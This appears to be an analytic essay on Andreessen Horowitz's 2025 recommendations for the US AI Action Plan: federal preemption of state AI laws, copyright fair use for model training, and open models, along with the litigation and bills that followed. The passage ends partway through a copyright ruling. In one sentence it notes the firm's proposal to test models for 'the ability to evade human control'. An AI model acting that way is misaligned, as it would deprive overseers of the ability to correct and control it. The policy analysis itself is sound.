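# Andreessen Horowitz's 2025 comments on the US AI Action Plan: state law preemption, training on copyrighted works and open source

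## What a16z asked the White House for in March 2025

In March 2025 Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI Action Plan. The firm wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to lead in regulating AI models. It also wanted the administration to confirm that copyright law lets developers train models on existing works, and to continue supporting open-source models. Legislators, litigants and companies were already fighting over all three issues, and a16z had investments that depended on the outcomes.

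### The request for comments

On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's 2023 order on AI, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave a group of senior officials 180 days to write an action plan. On February 6, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, asked the public what the plan should contain. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, collected the answers. NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) allowed each respondent one submission of at most 15 pages, due by March 15, and suggested some twenty topics, including open source development, intellectual property and regulation. OSTP had already announced that it wanted lighter rules, saying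 the plan was to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation".

NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* contains 10,068 responses, after the office removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to sort them. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) attributes about 93% of the responses to individuals. About 95% of these individual comments concerned copyright, with many discussing its importance to artists, and over 90% were very short, negative and thin on substance. By contrast, a16z's own summary of its submission covers copyright in two sentences. Organisations sent 721 responses, which IFP thought most likely to contain worked-out policy ideas. Of the 4,784 recommendations IFP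 extracted, 156 dealt with open-source AI.

Every respondent had to agree that the government could reuse its text in the plan "without attribution", which makes influence hard to trace. A similarity between the plan and one company's submission doesn't show that the company persuaded the government, especially where several companies asked for the same thing. *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by a member of the team behind the plan, credits federal agencies with sharpening the text and thanks the thousands of people and groups who commented.

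### What an action plan can and cannot do

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025, lists "recommended policy actions" for federal agencies. A president can tell agencies to review their own regulations, change what they buy or attach conditions to some grants. For example, the plan recommends keeping federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome AI regulations", while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws". A president cannot use such a document to amend a statute or bind a court, and two of a16z's three requests run into one of those limits.

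Federal leadership over AI models raises the question of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the proposal for AI as Congress overriding state laws with national standards. The power to do so comes from the supremacy clause of the Constitution, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* states that Congress must legislate to use it against state AI laws. Congress would also have to decide whether to displace every state law on AI or only those on model development, on applications or on dealings with end users.

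The legality of training on copyrighted works depends on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges apply it case by case, weighing four statutory factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. An administration can publish its opinion or file a brief, but a judge can disagree with either. Sag (2025), a law professor, thought that precedent favoured training, but urged in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, a separate submission to OSTP, that the government "must be ready to act" if courts ruled the other way. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the administration asked Congress to preempt state laws but left fair use to the courts, according to Jones Day's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026).

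A president can more easily deliver support for open models, since agencies can use and fund them within their budgets and can refrain from restricting them. The terms for these models are less settled. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are public. "Open source" in the strict sense requires more, and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* notes that the Open Source Initiative denies the label to Meta's models because of the restrictions Meta places on them. In its own comment to OSTP, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and institutions that favours open development, considered it premature to define "open-source AI" and wrote instead of models with public weights under a permissive licence. a16z's summary uses "open-source models" without defining the term.

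### The firm and its stake

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz in 2009. The firm says in *We raised $15B. Why?* that its latest funds took in over $15 billion, more than 18% of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025. In a later filing to the government, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), it calls itself "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers". Rules on who may build models, what data developers may train them on and whether developers may release the weights affect the value of those investments.

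The firm presents its politics as a defence of "Little Tech", its name for startups and small technology companies as opposed to large incumbents. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* that "Bad government policies are now the #1 threat to Little Tech". But four months later the two founders signed a joint statement, *AI for startups*, with Microsoft's chief executive and vice-chair (Nadella, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

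Most of the political money came after the submission. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that a16z, figures from OpenAI and other investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025, with $100 million to spend against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. By the following summer, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections) backed by OpenAI and a16z that aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's contributions before the 2026 midterm elections at over $180 million. That total covers OpenAI, Anthropic and several individuals besides Andreessen and Horowitz, so it does not measure a16z's share. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's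 Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports, citing current and former aides, that the firm is regularly the "first outside call" for top White House officials weighing moves on AI. They call Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, who also co-wrote the public summary of the March 2025 submission.

Critics give two reasons why this matters. Campaign Legal Center raises a concern about democracy, saying that a very small group with a direct interest in how government regulates AI is paying to help choose the people who will do the regulating. The other reason is the conduct of companies in a16z's portfolio. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, Johnston (2026) surveyed 18 of the firm's investments, including AI companion apps, gambling platforms and a company that hosts deepfake models. Johnston argued that many of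 these companies broke existing rules or designed products around gaps in consumer protection. If that is right, it bears on a16z's advice that government should rely mainly on existing law. But Johnston chose the "most notorious" cases, so the survey doesn't show how common such conduct is across the firm's holdings.

In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, Andreessen Horowitz says its funds run for 10 to 20 years, so it needs products that people trust and markets that last. It would count a boom that left behind "insecure, unsafe, or misleading" products as a failure. This is a fair reply to the charge that the firm chases quick valuations. It is a weaker answer to concerns about harm to outsiders, because a company can last twenty years even if its product harms people who never bought it.

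### The three pillars

*a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), published on March 14, summarizes the submission under three "policy pillars". This section is based on that summary, which links to a longer filing.

In the opening pillar, Ramaswamy and colleagues ask for a framework that puts American competitiveness first, including "the federal government's leadership role in regulating a national AI model market". They reason that the market for AI development is national by nature and affects commerce, national security and foreign relations, so Washington "must lead in promoting and regulating" it. States would keep the role of "policing harmful conduct within their borders". The word "preempt" does not appear, and the three do not say what should happen to existing state laws, or whether Congress should write a federal rule before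 the states give way. Read literally, the passage could support anything from a federal minimum standard to a complete bar on state regulation of models. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, had been blunter a month earlier, when he complained of a "state-by-state patchwork" in a Marketplace interview, *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025).

The next pillar is "Regulate harms, not AI model development". The summary compares AI to computers: no law dictates how to build one, but the law forbids using one to hurt somebody. On this view, government should enforce its existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights, antitrust, fraud and deceptive trade practices, and fill any gaps it finds. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that "using AI is not a defense" for anyone accused of breaking the law. They object that rules on development rest on "speculative fear", do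 not directly protect consumers, and weigh most on companies with few or no lawyers. A large part of the dispute over state law is about whether regulating harms can be separated from regulating development in practice.

The firm makes its copyright request in a brief passage at the very end of this pillar. It asks the White House to "clarify that existing copyright law protects" developers who train models, and says that getting this right is critical to American competitiveness. The firm treats the law as already on its side, so it asks for clarification rather than a new statute or exception. It doesn't use the phrase "right to learn", a common label for the industry's position, or address the questions that make the law difficult, such as how a developer obtained its copies and whether a model's output competes with the originals. The request fits a little oddly in this pillar, where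 the firm otherwise calls for vigorous enforcement of existing law. The two positions are consistent only if training is lawful, which copyright holders deny.

The remaining pillar, on infrastructure and talent, is mostly about public spending. The firm proposes a National AI Competitiveness Institute to give startups and researchers computing power, data and evaluation tools. It also proposes AI literacy programmes and support for new jobs such as data labelling, which it believes has given Chinese companies an advantage. In one sentence near the end of the pillar, the firm says it is vital that the United States "continue to support open-source models", because they lower barriers to entry and provide transparency. This is a modest request, since the firm asks only that existing support continue and names no programme, sum of money or restriction for the government to avoid.

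### Startups, lawyers and DeepSeek

The firm's requests rest on the argument that startups produce the important advances in AI, and that legal complexity burdens them more, relative to their size, than it burdens large companies. Rules that add complexity would therefore protect incumbents, and a country that weakens its startups would lose its lead to China. Andreessen Horowitz's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* contains the firm's fullest account of the burden on startups. There the firm argues that a startup that must change its product to satisfy a new state law has to take engineers away from building and selling it, so a patchwork of laws that merely burdens a large platform could "cripple Little Tech". Open models fit the argument because a small company can build on one without paying to train its own. On copyright, the summary mentions only national competitiveness,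 but OpenAI made the link to small companies in its own submission, arguing that uncertain access to data most hurts new entrants with limited budgets.

The argument about compliance costs is plausible, because much of the cost of reading and following a law does not shrink with the size of the company. The premise about startups is weaker. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that all the recent cutting-edge AI products came from startups and not from "Big Tech incumbents". That holds only if "startup" includes OpenAI, which by its own count had more than 400 million users that month. The firm opposes rules on development for the sake of companies with no lawyer on staff, but those companies had not built the leading models.

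The firm pointed to DeepSeek R1 as a reason for urgency. A Chinese company had released this reasoning model in January 2025 for anyone to download, and its performance came close to that of the best American systems. Perault called it a "Sputnik moment" in the Marketplace interview, and the summary presents it as proof that neglecting competitiveness may let other nations catch up. R1 is good evidence that the American lead was narrow, but not that state regulation had narrowed it. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, the state's bill on the safety of frontier models (the most capable ones), and Colorado's law on high-risk AI was not due to take effect until 2026. The firm had also begun complaining about bad policy half a year before R1's release. Platformer made the same observation about OpenAI and Meta, which cited DeepSeek in support of policies they had sought before the company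 was widely known.

### What OpenAI and Google asked for

OpenAI and Google were both more explicit about state law than a16z was in its summary. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and proposed that companies receive protection from liability, "including preemption" of state rules on the security of frontier models, in exchange for joining a voluntary partnership with the federal government. He acknowledges in a footnote that this "will require an act of Congress". Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asks the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". Google also wanted developers not to bear responsibility when customers misuse their models, which a16z's summary does not mention.

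All three wanted copyright law to allow training on copyrighted works. Lehane described this as a "freedom to learn" and warned that if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American companies had no fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer called it absurd to suppose that paying for licences would lose the race at once. Google argued more mildly that fair use and exceptions for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) let developers avoid long negotiations without much effect on rights holders. Rights holders disagreed, and more than 400 people from Hollywood signed a submission saying that AI companies should negotiate licences "just as every other industry does".

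The companies disagreed more about open models, and their positions roughly matched their commercial interests. Google's submission contains no request about them. Lehane called open versus closed models a "false choice" and wanted both built on American technology. Meta, which gives away the weights of its Llama models, spent most of its submission on open models and warned that export controls on them would leave DeepSeek to set the world's standard.

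## Should federal law displace state AI laws?

a16z's March 2025 summary was vague about state law, but the firm has argued for federal rules at length elsewhere. Matt Perault made the case in an essay that February, and in December 2025 the firm set out the legislation it wanted from Congress. Congress has not passed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

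### The case for national rules on AI models

A developer normally releases one model to the whole country. It cannot easily train one version for Texas and another for California, so when state rules differ, it will tend to follow the strictest. Legislators in one large state then make policy for people in the other 49, who can't vote them out. This is the best reason for leaving the regulation of models to Congress, and it applies whether the strictest rule is wise or foolish. Andreessen Horowitz's February essay argued that if "even a handful of states" diverged, companies might struggle to offer AI across state lines, and users might turn to foreign products, including Chinese ones.

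The essay compares AI with telecommunications, for which Congress created a national framework in the 1930s. The law that did so, the Communications Act of 1934, also set up a regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The comparison therefore supports replacing state rules with federal ones, but offers little support for removing state rules without replacing them.

a16z also objects to the kind of rule that many states have favoured. In a podcast recorded after the White House published its March 2026 framework, a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, Perault called audits and impact assessments "paperwork proposals" and doubted that an impact assessment would often prevent fraud. He preferred penalties for harmful use, which give companies a reason to take precautions and give victims some recourse. Collin McCune worried about schemes in which the ten biggest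 labs devise benchmarks for a regulator to approve, because those labs could write the tests to keep competitors out. That is a sensible worry about licensing and official benchmarks. It has less force against a duty to report accidents, especially if small companies are exempt.

The firm would therefore have Congress legislate on the "design, construction, and performance" of models and on liability for content and intellectual property, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) leading enforcement. States would enforce their own laws on crime, consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust, and would keep authority over fields they have traditionally regulated, such as insurance and education. The boundary is hardest to draw at "performance". If an employer's software rejects qualified applicants because of their race, a16z agrees that civil rights law should apply. But a state that required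 the software's maker to test for this before selling it would be regulating how a model performs, which a16z would reserve for Congress.

### Objections from states and safety advocates

The states' main objection is that Congress has written nothing to replace their laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described legislatures pressing ahead on chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes while Congress stalled. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who sponsored Illinois's bill on frontier developers, dismissed the president's threats: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Her bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. Republican governors had also objected to a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, citing child safety and states' rights, according to Addicting Info's explainer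 *Who gets to regulate AI?* (October 2026). Critics in both parties feared that a ban on state regulation would benefit the AI giants, but a16z says it would protect small companies from them.

Some state officials share the firm's concern about cost. When Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed the state's AI Act in 2024, he said he had "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition. News From The States names five other leading Colorado Democrats with similar concerns, including Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have had to enforce the act. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has vetoed some AI bills and signed narrower ones, and a16z quotes one of his veto messages with approval. Governors like these already restrain their legislatures, which weakens the argument that only Congress can do so.

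Safety advocates object that punishing harmful use comes too late for the worst harms. Liability works when a court can identify the wrongdoer and the wrongdoer can pay. If a model helps someone carry out a biological attack, money will not undo the harm, and a small startup could not pay the damages anyway. The developer may also be the only party able to discover the danger before release. California and New York therefore require developers of large advanced models to plan against catastrophes. The advocacy group CAIDP makes a related argument in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), contending that society "cannot meaningfully oversee powerful AI systems" if their makers can keep all the relevant facts hidden.

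On October 14, 2026, attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI under existing statutes against unfair and deceptive trade practices. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the suits allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. a16z would leave this kind of enforcement to the states, and the attorneys general needed no new AI statute for it. But courts will probably have to examine how OpenAI tested its models, so suits about harm also involve scrutiny of development. The suits also came years after ChatGPT's public release.

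### a16z's reply in the December 2025 roadmap

In the February 2025 essay, Andreessen Horowitz treated a moratorium as one option, with states holding off on regulation for a set period while researchers gathered evidence on its costs and benefits. That would not answer the objection that Congress has no rules of its own. The December roadmap proposes some federal rules, including extra protections for minors such as parental controls and protocols for users who mention suicide. It also proposes safe harbours, which would confirm that states can regulate the use of AI and that their courts can hear injury claims.

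The roadmap's national transparency standard would require the developer of a base model to disclose who built it, when it came out, what period its training data covers, what it is for, which languages it supports and on what terms people may use it. Less powerful models would be exempt. The standard would not require disclosures about safety testing or accidents, so it would be much weaker than the state laws on frontier models that it might displace.

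The firm concedes more on catastrophic risk. It suggests that a federal technical office test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with biological or nuclear attacks and "the ability to evade human control". The last is a property of the model itself, so a law against misuse by customers would not address it. But the roadmap places no duty on a developer whose model does badly in the tests. The firm asks only that the government manage capabilities based on "evidence, not headlines".

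The passage on cyberattacks is the weakest. a16z accepts that AI could let unskilled people strike infrastructure that only the most sophisticated attackers can threaten today. It then concludes that AI adds no new risk on balance, because defenders gain as well. That doesn't follow, because defenders gain only if they adopt the new tools, and a small water utility may be slow to do so.

### What state laws cost a small company

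People who want preemption often cite the number of state bills, as OpenAI did in its submission. A year later McCune spoke of thousands, while acknowledging that not all of them would pass. Companies have to comply only with bills that become law. States have passed hundreds of AI-related laws, according to Addicting Info, but these include rules on election deepfakes, sexual images and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, most of which a16z would leave to the states. Far fewer laws cover how developers build and test the most powerful models, and the main examples come from California, New York and Illinois.

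The cost of compliance is harder to establish. Neither the February essay nor the roadmap gives a figure in dollars or hours, and Colorado's leaders were predicting problems with a law that never took effect. Without measurements, the best way to judge the burden is to read the laws and see whom they cover.

Suppose a ten-person company sells software that ranks job applicants. It built the software by adapting an open-weight model, takes in $3 million a year, and has customers in New York, California and Colorado.

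New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the threshold for these duties at $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't apply to the startup. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but its requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports are also aimed at the largest developers and don't cover the startup.

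The startup cannot ignore Colorado, which repealed its 2024 act in May 2026 and replaced it with SB 26-189, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) explains. Companies must follow the new law from January 1, 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, including hiring. Addicting Info reports that the startup must give its customers documentation on the software's intended uses, limitations and known risks, and that the customers, as employers, must tell applicants they use such a system and explain a rejection within 30 days. Applicants can also ask to correct wrong data and can request human review where that is commercially reasonable. The startup will probably have to add features to help employers comply. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and through 2029 companies get a chance to fix a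 violation before they face a penalty.

This is real work for ten people, though it sounds more like writing a good manual than running a compliance department. The 2024 act would have meant more work, because it required companies to assess and manage the risk of algorithmic discrimination. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". If the startup also sold a generative product in California, AB 2013 would require it to disclose information about its training data, regardless of its revenue.

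a16z's argument about small companies therefore fits the current laws badly. A federal statute confined to model development would displace the frontier laws in New York and California, which the startup can ignore, and would probably leave the Colorado law, which it cannot. The firm does have an answer. Legislatures can lower a threshold, and a startup may hope to train large models itself one day. The laws might also have been broader without opposition from the industry: ABC News found that state lawmakers had retreated from wider bills after governors vetoed or derailed them as too onerous.

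### The moratorium and the Action Plan

House Republicans put a 10-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July, before the Action Plan appeared. The moratorium would not have set any federal standard, so a senator could favour national rules and still vote against it.

The Action Plan, released later that month, was milder. It recommends that agencies with discretionary funding for AI consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they make awards, and limit funding if the state's rules may make that funding less effective. It also asks the FCC to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work under the Communications Act. The plan leaves states free to pass "prudent" laws, which it describes only as laws that are not "unduly restrictive to innovation".

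None of these measures preempts state law. A state law that an agency dislikes stays in force, and companies must still obey it. A state can choose to keep its law and give up the grant. Agencies also can't attach any condition they like, because Congress decides how much discretion they have over each grant. The FCC can displace state rules only within the powers Congress gave it over communications, and the plan asks it for an evaluation, not a ruling.

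### The December 2025 order and the courts

In November 2025, Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That effort failed too, and on December 11 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some funding from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. By mid-June, ABC News had seen no indication that the administration had withheld money from any state.

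Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He is right, which is why the administration needs the courts. It joined its first case in April 2026, when the Justice Department intervened in a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 act, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the act violated equal protection because companies would have to consider race and sex to prevent unequal outcomes. The court never ruled on that argument against the original law. Both sides asked it to pause enforcement because legislators might amend the act, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported. Less than three weeks after the judge agreed, Polis signed the replacement. In October, Addicting Info described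 the fight over what remained as ongoing.

On July 1 the FTC voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means that courts infer a conflict between state and federal law that no statute spells out. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law named in the proposal. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In any case, a policy statement gives only the agency's opinion, which a court can reject.

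xAI has lost the early rounds of two other cases. In March a federal judge refused to block AB 2013, the California law on training data, finding that the company had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) covered the ruling), and xAI appealed. In September another judge refused to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI has appealed that decision as well.

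The Minnesota law, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, targets a specific harm, so it looks like a matter for the states under a16z's division of labour. The White House had also said it would not go after state laws that protect consumers and children. Yet Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department filed in support of xAI. In this case the administration has gone further against state law than a16z's published position would require.

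Winning such cases would not necessarily shift AI regulation to the federal government. xAI's challenge in Minnesota rests on the First Amendment, which binds Congress as well as the states. A ruling that a state may not force developers to disclose information could also endanger a federal transparency law, and a16z acknowledges in its roadmap that such mandates face constitutional limits.

### The March 2026 framework and Congress

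In its National Policy Framework, published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt conflicting state laws. It also recommended measures on children, communities, copyright and censorship. Perault was pleased that the framework included provisions against AI-assisted fraud and few proposals about development. McCune thought it would help Republicans in Congress by showing them what the president would sign. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

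Later bills adopted part of a16z's position and rejected another. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. a16z draws a similar line between development and use. But the draft required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", and ABC News reported "withering criticism" from key members of both parties.

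In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists requirements that include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. Perault had dismissed audits as paperwork. The bill would require them in exchange for a national standard, although its focus on the largest developers addresses much of a16z's complaint about startups. States could not place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but they would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses and people that use AI.

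Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats then won the House in the November midterms. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive. California or Illinois could then keep stricter rules for developers, and companies would still face the differing state rules that a16z wants Congress to end. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective, which Broadband Breakfast listed as an open question. The new House takes office in January, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that whatever it passes must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

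## May developers train on copyrighted works without permission?

a16z wanted Congress to write new rules on state law, but it has maintained since 2023 that existing copyright law already lets developers train models on other people's works without permission. Authors and publishers began suing developers over such training the same year. Judges have since found that training was fair use in two cases but not in a third, and a New York court has yet to rule in the most closely watched case.

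### From fair use to the "freedom to learn"

a16z (2023) relied on precedent in its October comments to the US Copyright Office. Courts had allowed companies to copy whole works to build search engines, video game emulators and a searchable index of books, because the companies wanted information from the works and were not republishing them. The firm argued that training is the same kind of copying, since it extracts "facts and statistical patterns" that nobody can own.

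The firm added that models seldom reproduce what they were trained on, citing research that found memorization rates of roughly 1% once developers had removed duplicates from the data. Even so, 1% of a billion texts is ten million. The firm also warned that a stricter rule would upset the "settled expectations" of people who had put billions of dollars into AI. But no court had ruled on generative AI when they invested, so they were predicting what the law would be, and investors normally bear the risk that their predictions are wrong.

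A year later the firm used broader language. In their joint statement of November 2024, Nadella and colleagues asserted a "right to learn" and objected to any reading of copyright that would stop machines from using data "to learn in the same way as people". Microsoft had a direct interest, because the New York Times had sued it and OpenAI in December 2023. In its March 2025 submission, the firm asked the White House to "clarify" existing law. It explained what it meant only in February 2026, in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026), which took up the phrase "freedom to learn" that OpenAI had used in its own submission.

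Perault accepts limits that the earlier statements had left vague. He agrees that a developer may not bypass a paywall just because it wants to learn from the content behind it, and that a publisher may sue over output substantially similar to its articles. He also wants publishers to be able to state their wishes through voluntary standards like robots.txt, a file in which site owners ask automated crawlers to leave certain pages alone.

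The essay also makes a new demand about contracts. Many websites and e-books now carry terms that forbid AI training. Perault argues that publishers should not be able to forbid by contract what copyright law allows, and cites a case in which a court refused to enforce X's terms of use against a company that collected public data from the site.

Suppose a newspaper sells subscriptions for $200 a year, on terms that forbid training. Perault counts a subscription as lawful access. If training is fair use, a developer could apparently buy one subscription and train on everything it covers, despite the terms. The newspaper could charge developers more only if it could tell them apart from ordinary readers. Letting developers ignore such terms would go well beyond clarifying existing law. Derek Slater, a copyright specialist who has done consulting work for a16z, called the law on such contracts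 "still a moving target" in *AI's Data Access Question*, an a16z podcast with Perault.

### The argument in four steps

The case for a right to learn runs as follows:

1. Copyright protects expression, such as an author's particular words, but not facts or ideas.
2. People may therefore learn from any work they can lawfully read, without asking the author.
3. Training a model is learning in the same sense.
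4. So developers may train on any work they can lawfully read, without a licence.

Nobody disputes the first step. The problems begin with the third, because a developer copies every work it trains on, while someone who reads a library book makes no copy. Copyright law restricts copying, so the comparison with reading can't settle the matter, and the developer still needs a defence for its copies, such as fair use. Slater has a better version of the step, which gives the right to the person using the machine rather than to the machine. This works well for a student who uses software to find common themes in thirty films, but it is less convincing for a company that copies millions of books and sells access to the result.

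Much also depends on what "lawfully" means. Perault's definition of lawful access includes "works found publicly available online", but he does not say whether that covers a pirated book that someone else has posted. Slater told the a16z podcast that he saw no easy distinction between a book in a file-sharing network and a page on the web, and if he is right, the requirement of lawful access excludes very little.

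### What creators object to

Cate Blanchett and Paul McCartney were among those who signed Hollywood's submission to the White House. According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*, the signatories accused OpenAI and Google of wanting to "remove all legal protections and existing guardrails". That charge would overstate a16z's position, which still allows claims over infringing output. Creators' organisations have made a more careful case in court.

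Their simplest complaint is about how developers got the books. In September 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs asked a judge to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyright by pirating books, copying them for training and "trading the books between them as currency". This complaint challenges the second step, because nobody has a right to learn from a stolen copy.

The complaint about competition is directed at the third. The News/Media Alliance represented more than 2,200 American publishers in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), and has since backed the publishers suing OpenAI. They contend that unlicensed copying yields products that compete with their work, Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. A person who reads a thousand romance novels may write ten, while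 a model trained on the same novels can produce thousands for almost nothing, so its effect on novelists differs even if the learning is alike.

Music publishers suing Anthropic say its model memorized complete song lyrics and readily repeats them. Four groups representing publishers and authors filed a brief supporting the music publishers (AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild, 2026). If the music publishers are right, training captured expression as well as facts, and the first step no longer protects the developer.

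Creators also dispute the conclusion itself, on the grounds that developers can buy licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that "robust licensing markets" for training already exist, so a developer that takes works for free deprives their owners of real income. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that owners have no right to control markets for transformative uses, meaning uses with a new purpose or character. He adds that many existing licences grant access to data or avoid a lawsuit, so they do not show that training itself requires payment. The owners' argument may be circular, because they lose a licence fee only if the law entitled them to one. But the deals are evidence that some developers can pay.

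### Would licensing favour the largest companies?

a16z's main reply is that a duty to license would hand the industry to whoever has the most money. In 2023 it predicted royalties of "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year" under any scheme that paid individual owners more than a negligible sum. It also compared training with the Music Modernization Act, under which the Copyright Office had struggled to match royalties to owners for some 25 million musical works. Training data contains billions of works, many with owners whom nobody can identify.

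Sag agrees about the scale. He writes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that licensing can work for millions of rights but not billions, and that the deals in the news cover a tiny fraction of the data that leading models need. Startups have no source of data comparable to Google's YouTube, where Slater says users upload as much video every five hours as the whole Warner Brothers catalogue contains.

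These points show that nobody could license everything, but they don't rule out licensing books and newspapers, whose owners are often easy to find and eager to sell. In 2023, a16z called such deals "irrelevant" because they would cover only a small part of what a model needs. That is an argument against requiring a licence for every work, but not against requiring payment only where a working market exists.

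The benefit to startups is also less direct than the firm suggests. The hiring-software company in the earlier example adapts an open-weight model, so it would not have to license the model's training data. Licensing costs would fall on the few companies that train large models from scratch, although they might then charge more or stop releasing weights. Microsoft, which could afford licences better than almost anyone, signed the statement on the right to learn, so either it did not expect licensing to protect it from smaller competitors or it valued free data more than that protection.

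Authors are divided. The Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers who want their work to circulate widely, supports treating training as fair use. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) lists the author Kevin Kelly and the journalist Ron Suskind among those who filed on OpenAI's side. Khosla Ventures, another venture capital firm, also filed on OpenAI's side.

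### How judges have weighed the four factors

On February 11, 2025, a month before a16z told the White House that existing law protected training on copyrighted works, a federal judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had done such training. Ross had used headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, to train a rival search tool. Headnotes are short summaries, written by Westlaw's editors, of the points of law in a court decision. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2025) describes the ruling as the first by a US court on fair use and AI training data.

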